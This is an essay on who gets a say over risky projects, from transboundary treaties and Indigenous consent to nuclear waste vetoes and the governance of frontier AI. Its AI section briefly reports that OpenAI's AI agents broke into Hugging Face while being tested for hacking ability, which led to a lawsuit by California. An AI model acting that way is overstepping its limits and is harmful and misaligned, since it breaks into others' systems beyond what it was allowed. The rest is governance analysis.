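Two treaties, mainly among European countries, bind the states that have joined them. The first is the *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (1991), known as the Espoo Convention, from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). A state planning a listed project, such as a nuclear power station, must notify any country that may suffer significant harm, and must do so no later than it tells its own public. Residents of the affected country must get a chance to comment equivalent to the one given to residents of the state planning the project. Talks between the two countries can include the option of not building. The planning state must take "due account" of the comments and talks and send the affected country its decision with reasons, but it still makes the decision itself.

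Britain approved a nuclear power station at Hinkley Point in 2013 without notifying other countries, because it thought significant harm abroad was unlikely. In 2016 the committee that monitors the Espoo Convention found that Britain had failed to comply, since nobody could rule out such harm after a major accident. Britain then invited other countries to comment, and construction went ahead.

The treaty also excludes impacts that are "exclusively of a global nature". It covers a chemical plant that might poison a neighbouring country, but it might not cover a project whose only effect abroad was to change the global climate. Solar geoengineering would probably fall between the two, because its effects would differ by region.

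The *Aarhus Convention* (1998) gives rights to people and associations rather than to governments. They can take part in decisions on projects such as waste plants while "all options are open", and officials must publish the reasons for their decisions. People and associations can then ask a court or another independent body to review whether a decision was lawful, in substance as well as procedure. The review must be timely and not prohibitively expensive, and the reviewers must be able to order a project halted where appropriate. States may not discriminate by citizenship or place of residence, so a farmer across the border has these rights too.

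On paper, this meets most of the conditions for an effective right to contest. But if the country's law allows a risky project and officials have followed the procedure, the farmer will lose.

### Consent for Indigenous peoples

Some groups can refuse a project. The usual standard for Indigenous peoples is free, prior and informed consent, which means they agree without coercion, before the project starts and knowing what it involves. This standard appears throughout a declaration that the United Nations (2007) adopted by 144 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all endorsed it later. The declaration is not a treaty, so it doesn't bind states by itself.

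For most decisions, states must consult Indigenous peoples "in order to obtain" their consent. This applies to laws that affect them and to projects on their land, such as mines. Governments have tended to read the phrase as requiring them only to seek consent, while many Indigenous organisations think governments must get it.

The wording is stricter in two cases. States may not relocate Indigenous peoples without their consent, and must take effective measures to ensure that nobody stores or disposes of hazardous materials on their land without it. On the governments' reading, then, a state must get consent to bury nuclear waste on Indigenous land but only has to seek it for a mine. The rule for military activities is looser because a "relevant public interest" can take the place of consent, so a government could find it easier to justify testing a weapon on Indigenous land than storing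 the test's waste there.

Two months after the declaration, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007) made a similar distinction in a binding judgment. The Saramaka are descendants of Africans who escaped slavery and settled in the forests of Suriname. A dam flooded much of their land in the 1960s, and the government later let companies log and mine in the rest without the Saramaka's agreement.

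The judges allowed such projects, but Suriname generally had to consult the Saramaka, share the benefits with them and assess the environmental and social effects beforehand. For large projects that could affect the integrity of the Saramaka's land and natural resources, Suriname also had to obtain their consent, as the Inter-American Court of Human Rights confirmed in a 2008 interpretation of the judgment. The court explained that these safeguards protect the Saramaka's special relationship with their territory, which ensures their survival as a people.

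The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Suriname to recognise a right to withhold consent "when necessary". Someone still has to decide which projects are large enough to require consent, and a government that wants a mine has a reason to understate its size. Enforcement was also slow. In a later compliance ruling, the court was still asking Suriname whether it had reviewed the concessions granted before the judgment.

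Even a limited right to refuse can change the consultation that comes before it, because a company that needs a people's agreement has to find out what they would accept. If the company only has to consult them, it can hold the meeting and go ahead without finding that out.

### Towns that can refuse nuclear waste

Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 gave municipalities a veto over hosting a nuclear waste store, and neither the government nor parliament could overrule it. The council of Eurajoki, on the west coast, agreed to host one in January 2000 by 20 votes to 7. Parliament approved the plan in May 2001 by 159 to 3, and the government licensed construction in 2015.

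Swedish municipalities also have a veto, but the government can override it for a waste store of the utmost national importance. It can't override the veto if another site is more suitable, or if another municipality with a suitable site would probably accept the store. In the 1990s the waste company, SKB, looked at two northern municipalities. About 71% of voters in Storuman rejected further studies in 1995, as did 54% in Malå in 1997, and SKB left both. In 2009 it chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar. The council approved the store by 38 votes to 7 in October 2020, so the government didn't need the override when it gave its permission in January 2022.

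Before SKB chose between Östhammar and Oskarshamn, the Swedish nuclear industry promised the two municipalities investments worth up to 2 billion kronor, with three quarters going to the one not chosen. The money therefore didn't look much like a price for taking the waste, which may be why it caused less trouble than the payments in the Swiss survey.

Nevada had a much weaker veto. In 1987 Congress limited the search for a nuclear waste site to Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles from Las Vegas. The state could file a notice of disapproval, but a simple majority in each house of Congress could override it. President George W. Bush recommended the site in February 2002, and Governor Kenny Guinn filed Nevada's disapproval in April. The House of Representatives voted to override it by 306 to 117 in May, and the Senate followed in July after a decisive procedural vote of 60 to 39. If the override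 had needed two thirds of each house, as it does for a president's veto, the 60 votes in the Senate would have been six too few.

Nobody built the store. Nevada kept fighting it in court, and in 2004 judges threw out a federal safety standard that stopped at 10,000 years. Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who opposed the store, became Senate majority leader in 2007. The government tried to withdraw its licence application in 2010, and Congress soon stopped paying for the project.

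A veto may make people more willing to accept a risk, since they can consider a proposal more calmly if they know they can refuse it. But three countries are too few to separate the effect of the veto from the effect of living with the industry. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power stations, where many residents worked. Nevada had a long history of nuclear weapons tests but no power reactors, and the two Swedish municipalities that voted no had no nuclear plants either.

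People can also lose a veto after they use it. Voters in the Swiss canton of Nidwalden rejected plans for a waste store in 1995 and again in 2002. A federal law that took effect in 2005 then abolished the cantons' power to refuse.

### A test flight that never took off

The Saami Council had no legal veto when it objected to a Harvard experiment in 2021. The council represents the Sámi, an Indigenous people whose homeland stretches from Norway to north-western Russia. Harvard's researchers wanted to study how particles released high in the atmosphere would reflect sunlight. Their first flight, from the Esrange Space Center in northern Sweden, would have tested the balloon and its equipment without releasing any particles.

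In February 2021 the council and Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee, which recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had consulted the Swedish public, including the Sámi. At the end of March the Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that runs Esrange, called off the flight. In June the council and 35 other Indigenous groups asked Harvard to stop all its work on solar geoengineering (Risse 2023, *On the Role of Solar Geoengineering in Combatting Climate Change*). Harvard ended the experiment in March 2024. The council's objection clearly helped stop the Swedish flight, but its part in Harvard's later decision is less certain.

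The council opposed manipulating the climate anywhere. Its objection had little to do with local danger, since a balloon carrying instruments threatened almost nobody. But the launch site was in the Sámi homeland, which gave the council a particular claim to object, and the researchers needed a Swedish company and a cautious advisory committee to agree.

This kind of refusal works only on people who care about their reputation. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico without asking the government or local people. Mexico announced a ban in January 2023.

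Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, argues that the university should give Indigenous views much more weight, because nobody can ask future generations what they think and Indigenous ecological thought may be the best available substitute. But he thinks Harvard should have told the council that it respectfully disagreed, and then held the test somewhere else. That would have been consultation, but the council would have lost its influence over the project once the test moved.

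### Who gets a veto, and over what

| Who is exposed | What they can refuse | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, and other states across a border from a project | Nothing | Does not apply |
| Indigenous peoples, under the UN declaration | Relocation, and hazardous materials on their land | Nobody on paper, but the declaration is not binding |
| The Saramaka | Large projects that could affect the integrity of their land | Nobody, but they may have to argue about what counts as large |
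| Finnish municipalities | A waste store | Nobody |
| Swedish municipalities | A waste store | The government, under narrow conditions |
| Nevada | A waste store | A simple majority in each house of Congress |
| The Saami Council | Nothing in law | Anyone willing to hold the test elsewhere |

Everyone in the table with a legal power to refuse a project has authority over, or recognised rights to, the land where it would stand. The size of the risk doesn't explain who gets a veto. The 2001 articles cover disasters but give no affected state a veto, while the council of Eurajoki in Finland could refuse a store that engineers had designed to leak almost nothing for thousands of years. Swedes living across the sea from Eurajoki had no veto over that store. Similarly, the Basel Convention of 1989 forbids shipping hazardous waste to a country without that country's written consent.

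The size of the risk matters more to when people with rights to the land can refuse a project. The Saramaka are entitled to consultation about a small project and to a veto over one that could damage their territory as a whole. The UN declaration similarly distinguishes ordinary projects from hazardous waste.

A claim to the land isn't enough to give people a formal right to object if the law doesn't recognise it. The Western Shoshone regard Yucca Mountain as theirs under an 1863 treaty, but American law allowed a tribe to file a disapproval of a nuclear waste store only if it would be on the tribe's reservation.

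There are good reasons to give hosts the veto. Hosts are easy to identify, which answers one of Hansson's objections to requiring consent. Some of the harm falls on them alone, and a people like the Saramaka could cease to exist as a people if they lost their land. A host's refusal also usually moves a project instead of ending it, as in Sweden, which still found a site after Malå refused.

A host's veto does little for neighbours who share the danger, and if the danger is global, it may protect nobody, including the host. A town that refuses a waste store is safer if the company builds it 500 kilometres away, but refusing a laboratory that could start a worldwide pandemic leaves a country's people about as exposed as before if the laboratory opens somewhere else.

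## What say do people exposed to frontier AI risk have now?

Frontier AI has host communities too, and American towns can often refuse to let a company build a data centre on their land. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed having one in their community. A refusal spares the town some noise and perhaps a higher electricity bill, but the company can still train the same model in another state.

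A few American companies build the most capable models, and Chinese developers are some months behind them. As of December 2026, Americans can vote for the politicians who could regulate these companies and can sue the companies in American courts. Europeans have some legal protection against them. Most other people have neither a vote nor legal protection, though a small number have answered questions in a consultation.

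### What the consultations asked

| Consultation | Who took part | What the organisers asked | Who had to act on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | What principles a chatbot should follow | Nobody |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | How to collect public views on AI | Nobody |
| EU code of practice, 2024–25 | About 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and others | What was wrong with drafts of the code | Nobody, but the finished code affects how regulators treat companies |
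| UN dialogue, 2026 | Governments, with companies, researchers and civil groups | How countries should cooperate on AI | Nobody |

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, ran its exercise with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. It trained a test model on the public's principles, and *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, recounts that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. Little of this reached Claude. In March 2024 Anthropic reported adding one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to Claude's principles. In January 2026 it published a new "constitution" for Claude, a document on how the model should behave. A small internal team wrote it with input from a few outside experts and from Claude.

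OpenAI paid ten teams to build prototypes. Landemore advised the programme and thinks it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done. In 2025 OpenAI asked the public more directly. It had over 1,000 people from several countries judge its models' answers, then changed some of its rules for the models.

These exercises had a little influence, but only over how chatbots talk to people. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, complains that the companies ask how people would tweak the machine but never whether it should exist. That seems right about catastrophic risk, since a rule about disability rights doesn't affect whether a company trains a more dangerous model next year. If a company thinks 1,000 people with an hour to spare can't judge such a question, it could give people as much time and expert help as the French climate convention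 had.

The later exercises reached more foreigners. In 2025 Anthropic had an AI interviewer question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week, mostly about how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The interviews left out people who bear the risk without using Claude.

The EU's code of practice addresses the danger more directly. It explains how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers risks such as biological weapons and loss of human control. Thirteen independent experts wrote it and published it in July 2025, after about 1,000 participants had commented on drafts. The developers also had separate workshops with the experts. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the underlying duties are law, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026.

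Under the code, each company sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable and has to justify them to regulators. The regulators can question those criteria, but neither Europeans nor their parliament chose them.

Of the four, only the UN dialogue includes governments from every region by default. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and scheduled the first full meeting for Geneva in July 2026. Its purpose is to share experience and discuss cooperation, and the chairs summarise the discussion. A country that fears a model built in California can say so there, but the United States told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI. The dialogue gives such a country much less than Spain had in the Lake Lanoux case, where France had to consider Spain's interests and try to satisfy them.

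### Elections and polls

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. AI was a campaign issue, but the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as the main topics. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Voters worried mainly about extinction would often have found no candidate talking about it.

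Transformer also thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but President Donald Trump can veto it. According to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these laws requires a company to get approval from the public or a legislature before it trains or releases a model. They do make other ways of having a say more useful, because voters and litigants need to know about an incident before they can object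 to it.

About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. Even people who live in a country that builds advanced models may have no vote on them. China's 1.4 billion people, for example, have no competitive national elections.

Polls cost less than elections and can ask about one issue at a time. In late September 2026, the communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered US voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Random error for a sample that size is about three percentage points either way, so it is fairly safe to conclude that most registered voters opposed companies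 building it.

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% of Americans would support independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. It also cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. Because that question combines AI development with data centres, some people might support the pause only because they worry that data centres will raise electricity costs, as 77% did in the Reuters/Ipsos survey.

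A poll can't replace a vote. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, the 58% had not heard the arguments on both sides, and nobody told them what new medicines they might give up. Nobody had to act on the result either. Still, the poll is evidence against the claim that the American public has consented to superintelligence.

### Nobody exposed holds a veto

No public can veto a frontier model. In an October 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, made the best-known call for something like that power. It asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably.

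The second condition would give the public power to keep the ban in place, but the statement doesn't specify which public, or how to measure its support. A poll of Americans would be the easiest test, and at present the condition would not be met even if it required only a simple majority. A world referendum might go either way. Counting a majority as buy-in has the same problem as Häggström's "solid majority", because it leaves out the people who said no.

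A ban also needs someone able to enforce it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies write that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but they don't ask for a slowdown now.

In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested that large-scale AI hardware should keep running only if three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The approval would cover every machine at once, so the signatories couldn't switch off one company and spare another. Buterin meant it as a way to pause for a year or two in an emergency.

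Most vetoes protect the status quo, but here the machines would shut down by default unless all three bodies kept agreeing to run them. If each body had a 1% chance of refusing in any week, independently of the others, the machines would have only a 21% chance of running for a year without interruption (0.99 to the power of 156). Requiring only two of the three signatures would make accidental shutdowns much rarer, but it would also let two bodies overrule a third that had noticed a real danger. Under either rule, the three bodies would hold the power, and people at risk would share in it only as far as those bodies answered to them.

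So far the American government has mostly pushed the companies the other way. Austin reports that Trump threatened them with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. In late September 2026, the companies' leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House that is "morally binding", according to its text.

### Suing after the event

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the company was testing their hacking abilities. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

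The case avoids some of the obstacles that defeated the collider's opponents in Hawaii. The harm has already happened, and the defendant is a company based in California. If the state wins and the court orders better safeguards, people everywhere could benefit. But the state decides whether to bring such a case and what to ask for, and only Californians can vote for a different attorney general if they think it has asked for too little.

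A private person worried about a future model has much less chance in court, because a federal judge would probably apply the standing test that Wagner failed. California's and New York's AI safety laws let only the state's attorney general seek penalties and give the public no right to sue over a violation.

The EU's AI Act lets anyone complain to a national regulator about a breach, but only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The act's specific right to complain about those models belongs to companies that build products on them, and a complaint doesn't suspend a release.

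OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also plan to set up their own reviewer, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate testing before release and reports of incidents. They modelled it on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Austin objects that the brokers' body works because a federal agency supervises it, and this one would have no supervisor. The new authority may well catch dangerous faults, since rival companies have the expertise to find them. But the companies would pay for it, so it wouldn't give outsiders the independent forum that a right to contest requires.

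### Who pays for the harm?

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability that would have made it easier to prove a company at fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A revised directive on defective products remains, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was negligent. If the technology makes the defect or its link to the injury excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it.

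The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. A company can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for a model that behaves well in every test and then does something new.

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so victims rely mainly on state law about negligence and defective products. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and the parties later settled. The courts are still working out when a chatbot counts as a product. Claims over harms that spread would be harder to win. If an AI model helped someone release a virus, the victims would have to show that the model made a difference and that the company should be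 liable for a criminal's use of it.

None of this pays anyone for bearing a risk that hasn't yet caused harm. Nobody has adopted the punitive damages for near-catastrophes that Weil proposed or the universal share of profits that Bostrom proposed. Kornbluh reports that Anthropic warned investors, before selling shares to the public, that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Investors who disliked that could decline to buy shares, but everyone else is exposed to the same models without having been offered a choice.

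### "Who elected you and Sam Altman?"

Anderson Cooper put that question to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg 2025, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*). According to CBS's own account, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and gave this as a reason to regulate AI.

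The argument resumed a year later, when Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought humanity should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that efficiency no more justified giving up self-determination to a machine than to an autocrat. He also distinguished letting AI govern people from letting it do a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

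Altman has called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". Amodei thinks some unnamed rivals talk about human control for commercial and political advantage without changing what they build. But even if every chief executive sincerely wants to keep humans in control, that doesn't settle which humans. If a company's board approved every action of its AI, humans would be in control, but the public would have no more say than before.

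Amodei has said more than most about who should decide. Lovely quotes him telling CBS in September 2026 that he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" of AI by several democratically elected governments. He worried that one government could abuse it as easily as one company could. He said this arrangement would take years. That February, he had suggested that representative governments might contribute to Claude's constitution, but not yet, because legislatures are so slow.

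Lovely's best objection is about timing. Amodei has written that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. If both forecasts are right, the decisions that joint governance was meant to cover will be made before it is in place.

His other objection is that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all, and that no public would agree to it. The polls give that some support, though 58% against in one survey doesn't show that every country would refuse. A defender of the companies could also reply that elected legislatures have been free to ban this work and haven't, and that in a democracy people may usually do what the law allows. That is a reasonable answer to an American but a poor one to someone in Vanuatu, whose parliament could ban frontier AI without affecting any company that builds it.

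Amodei can also say that if Anthropic stopped, its rivals would carry on and the public would have no more say than it has now. This is probably true of a single company, and it supports the joint rules he asks for. But the defence is weaker because the company building the technology is also deciding how long the world can wait for those rules.

Austin accuses officials as well as executives of deciding in private meetings. She quotes Altman's view that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency. Altman was defending looser guardrails, which do give the model's users more freedom, but a person harmed by what a user does with the model hasn't exercised any agency.

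### What power would a world assembly have?

Landemore wants to consult the whole world about AI. She and two co-authors proposed a global process of randomly chosen citizens in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). By August 2026 she thought there might be too little time for this, and suggested that AI companies start by using their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people. The result would be a global constitution for AI that no court could enforce, which she compares to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments break the declaration every day, but their critics can still cite it.

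A month later, Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, called for a citizens' assembly independent of both the companies and national governments. They think the assembly could help even without the power to give orders, because the race resembles a stag hunt. In that game, every hunter would rather catch a stag together than a hare alone, but goes after the hare for fear that the others will. On this view, the companies and governments mainly need assurance that their rivals are holding back too. That requires verification, which outside evaluators could provide, and a witness all sides believe, a role the assembly could fill.

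Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 units to each of five companies, racing is worth 1, and holding back while anyone else races is worth nothing. A company should hold back only if the chance that all four rivals will do the same is above 25%. If it thinks each rival has an independent 60% chance of holding back, the chance that all four will is 13%, so it races. If a trusted assembly with no legal authority raised that 60% to 80%, the chance for all four would be 41%, and holding back would become the better choice.

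But this works only if everyone prefers the stag. If racing ahead is worth 5 units to one company or government, it will race however much it trusts the others. Austin quotes an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, saying that "we need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely". If the US or Chinese government means that literally, an assembly would need the power to stop someone, because vouching for people won't slow the race.

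## Does being unable to leave strengthen the claim to a say?

Someone who distrusts the companies racing to build superintelligence can cancel a chatbot subscription, but they will be in just as much danger afterwards. This may give them a stronger claim to a say than they would have over a product they could refuse, depending partly on what leaving would have done for them.

### Exit and voice

The standard account of leaving comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, people may leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Either can alert managers to the problem and push them to fix it. Hirschman thought economists relied too much on exit, while people in politics often treated it as desertion or treason.

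Easy exit can weaken voice. Taylor (2017), in *Exit Left*, retells Hirschman's example of a declining public school. The parents who care most about education move their children first, and they would also have fought hardest to improve the school. The same could happen near a chemical plant. If 20 of 100 families can afford to move, and they include the only lawyer and the only chemist, the other 80 will face the same danger with less chance of reducing it.

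But being able to leave can also give people more say. A husband is more likely to listen to his wife's complaints if he knows she could afford to leave him. Taylor, a political theorist, concludes that as leaving gets easier, the most vulnerable people first become less secure, because the better-off leave without them, and then more secure, once they can credibly threaten to leave too. He therefore favors helping poorer people leave, for example with relocation vouchers. Near the plant, this might mean requiring the company to buy the home of anyone who wanted to move, but no such scheme could work for a danger that covers the whole planet.

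In *Voting with Your Feet*, the political theorist Mark Warren (2011) argues that the power to leave should be as central to democracy as votes and voice. Leaving can take little effort, and it is especially useful to people who have no effective voice. A parent who never speaks at a school meeting can still move their child to another school if one is available. Taylor notes that Warren is much less hopeful about moving house as a check on governments and is more interested in exit from bodies such as political parties. When people cannot escape a risk, they lose this power, and those without an effective voice may need it most.

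### Does a closed exit make people louder?

When people can't leave, complaining is their only recourse, and Hirschman expected them to do more of it, though they may also stay silent. The political scientists William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder built a model in 2017 in which complaints have power only if the people making them could leave. One of their examples is Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the country's stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low because the family could have moved its money abroad.

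*Taking Voice Seriously* objects that the model leaves out how people come to organise. In one example, a dictator wants to multiply water charges by five. Nobody can give up water, so people have a strong reason to protest together, and the first signs of protest may make the dictator back down. On this account, governments respond best when leaving is either very easy or practically impossible, and worst in between. This is a theory, and the article calls for experiments and other studies to test such ideas.

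The water example only partly applies to catastrophic risk. Everyone notices a higher water bill, but a 1% chance of disaster changes nothing in daily life unless the disaster happens. A government also needs its people's taxes or at least their obedience, while an AI company needs nothing from most of the people it endangers. The company may even be able to threaten to move its laboratories abroad, which would give it the same kind of power over a legislature as the Wallenbergs had. People who can't leave may therefore have a greater need for a formal say but little power to win one.

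### The man on the ship

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying in a country can show consent to its ruler only if people think they have a choice. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages can't really emigrate. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who doesn't consent to the master's rule by staying, because he "must leap into the ocean, and perish, the moment he leaves her". A similar objection could be made to a developer who argues that people accept a risk by continuing to live with it.

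Hume thought the truest tacit consent by residence came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. A family that moves to a valley below a well-known dam is a little like that foreigner, provided it could have afforded to live elsewhere. A family that was there before the dam is more like Hume's peasant, who is too poor to leave his country. When a danger is global, everyone is in the position of Hume's man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea, so nobody can infer consent from their staying.

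Hume's example shows that the man's staying on the ship doesn't count as consent, but it doesn't show that he is owed a vote on where the ship goes. Showing what he is owed takes another argument. Hume himself called consent the best foundation a government could have, but thought it so rare that governments must also have some other foundation.

### From a closed exit to a say

One such argument starts from three checks on power that Taylor discusses, which are exit, voice and constitutional limits. It can be set out in four steps:

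1. People can have three kinds of protection from someone with power over them. They can leave, they can influence what that person does, or they can rely on outside limits, such as a safety law that courts enforce.
2. Anyone whom others expose to a grave risk should have adequate protection.
3. If the risk is inescapable, leaving gives them none.
4. Influence and outside limits therefore have to provide all of it.

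Being unable to leave is a good argument for stronger protection, but it doesn't establish that people are owed a say, because limits on the risk set by others might be enough. A regulator could keep the chance of a dam failure below one in a million a year without consulting anyone in the valley. The residents would have no say, but they might be better protected than people who vote on their dam and choose a cheaper, weaker one.

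The argument for protecting residents supports giving them a say only if we add a premise about domination, the idea behind Pettit's case for a right to contest. The premise is that people should not be subject to power they have no control over. A regulator that could relax the limit whenever it liked would have such power over the residents, however well it behaved. If the premise is right, the residents need some control over whoever sets and enforces the limit, as well as the limit itself. The premise doesn't settle which form their say should take.

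Someone who cares only about safety can reject the premise about domination, since residents whose dam never fails have come to no harm. But that person still has a reason to give residents a say if it makes the limit last longer. If there is a 5% chance each year that officials drop an inconvenient limit, it has a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. If letting residents challenge the officials reduced that yearly chance to 1%, the limit would have an 82% chance of lasting 20 years. This reason for a say depends on residents protecting the limit well. If independent courts would protect it just as well without them, only the premise about domination still supports giving them a say.

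Taylor accepts that domination is wrong but usually prefers to remedy it by helping people leave. He worries that officials empowered to strengthen people's voice directly, for example by regulating employers, would abuse that power. But he concedes that escaping an abusive national government is very hard for anyone except large corporations and a global elite, so voice remains extremely important in dealing with national governments. That concession applies even more strongly when people have no other country to escape to.

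### How closed is the exit?

Exits can be open, expensive, partial or completely closed.

| Danger | What leaving takes | What leaving achieves |
|---|---|---|
| An unsafe product | Buying something else | Protects the buyer and costs the seller a sale |
| An accident at a nearby plant | Giving up a home and perhaps a job | Protects the household but may cost the plant's owner nothing |
| A changed climate | Moving somewhere less badly affected, if another country will allow it | Avoids some of the harm |
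| Human extinction | No move is possible | Nothing |

Cancelling a chatbot subscription is one kind of exit, but it leaves the person exposed to the danger. It does put a little pressure on the company. If a million people each cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose $240 million a year, or about 0.5%.

Being unable to leave adds to people's losses only if they would otherwise have left, although it can also take away a useful threat to leave. Suppose a family living near a plant faces 30 units of expected harm if it stays. If moving costs 10 units, the family can move and limit its loss to 10. If moving costs 50, it will stay and lose 30. Raising the cost of moving from 50 to a million doesn't increase that loss, because the family would have stayed anyway. Many people would give up almost everything they own to escape extinction, so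 having no exit makes them much worse off.

"Move if you don't like it" is a poor answer even when people can move, because the family that leaves still loses 10 units as a result of someone else's decision.

### Inescapable but not a ground for a veto

People often have no veto over effects they cannot escape. Those who hate a new slang word will hear it anyway, but it does them almost no harm. Nozick's rejected suitors are a harder case, because a broken heart can be both serious and inescapable.

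Warren argues in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* that the all-affected principle protects people's essential interests in developing their abilities and governing their own lives. The more a decision affects those interests, the stronger a person's claim to be included in making it. Letting the suitors overrule the woman's decision about whom to marry would impose an essential life choice on her, so the principle counts against giving them that power. A company that wants to build a dangerous dam can't easily use the same defence, since its owners can govern their own lives without the dam.

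Being unable to leave strengthens a claim to a say that rests on something else, such as a threat to people's lives. Even a very strong claim needn't be a claim to a veto. Warren lists other powers that people can use, including protest, legal standing and representation by advocacy groups.

### The master is aboard too

AI developers can point out that human extinction would kill them too. Taylor considers a similar argument about schools, that if rich and poor had to use the same public schools, everyone would be "in the same boat" and might work together to improve them. He thinks this is unrealistic because rich parents would find a way out, for instance by moving to a better school district. Executives might likewise be able to partly escape a lesser catastrophe, for instance by staying in a remote house during a pandemic. But nobody could buy their way out of extinction, so developers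 do share that risk with everyone else.

Sharing the danger gives the developers a reason to be careful, but they may still want to take more risk than other people do. The founder in the earlier profit-sharing example, with 100 units to gain and 200 to lose, benefits on average at any risk below one third. An ordinary person with the same 200 units to lose but only 10 to gain benefits on average only if the risk is below about 5%. At a 20% risk, the founder has a reason to go ahead and the ordinary person has a reason to object, although both would die in the disaster. They may also disagree about how large the risk is.

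Even if the master of Hume's ship and his passengers had identical interests and beliefs, they wouldn't share control. The master would presumably drown if the ship sank, so he has a strong reason to avoid the rocks. But if he misreads the chart, a passenger who notices the mistake can't change course. Someone who cares only about safety should still count the master's presence as real protection. It protects better against carelessness than against overconfidence, and the thought of dying in a disaster won't deter a developer who sincerely believes that a model is safe.

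### When the status quo is inescapable too

The risks of not building a technology can also be inescapable. If the ship were leaking, half the passengers might want to make for a nearby harbour surrounded by rocks, and the other half might want to stay at sea and keep pumping. Nobody can get off, so both groups can say they will live or die with the decision.

Neither a person with a fatal disease that advanced AI might cure nor a person who fears that the AI will kill everyone can leave for a world where the decision went the other way. Because this is true of both, it can't show whether to build the AI. It does count against letting the developer decide alone, and against giving either person a veto, since the other couldn't escape that person's choice.

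People who want a cure may be less trapped than people who fear the launch, though. Some of them might get a cure another way, perhaps from AI designed only for medical research, while nobody could escape extinction. A treatment that arrives five years late would also still help many patients. But it would be too late for a patient with two years to live, who is as trapped as anyone who fears the launch.

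## What has to be justified to each person exposed?

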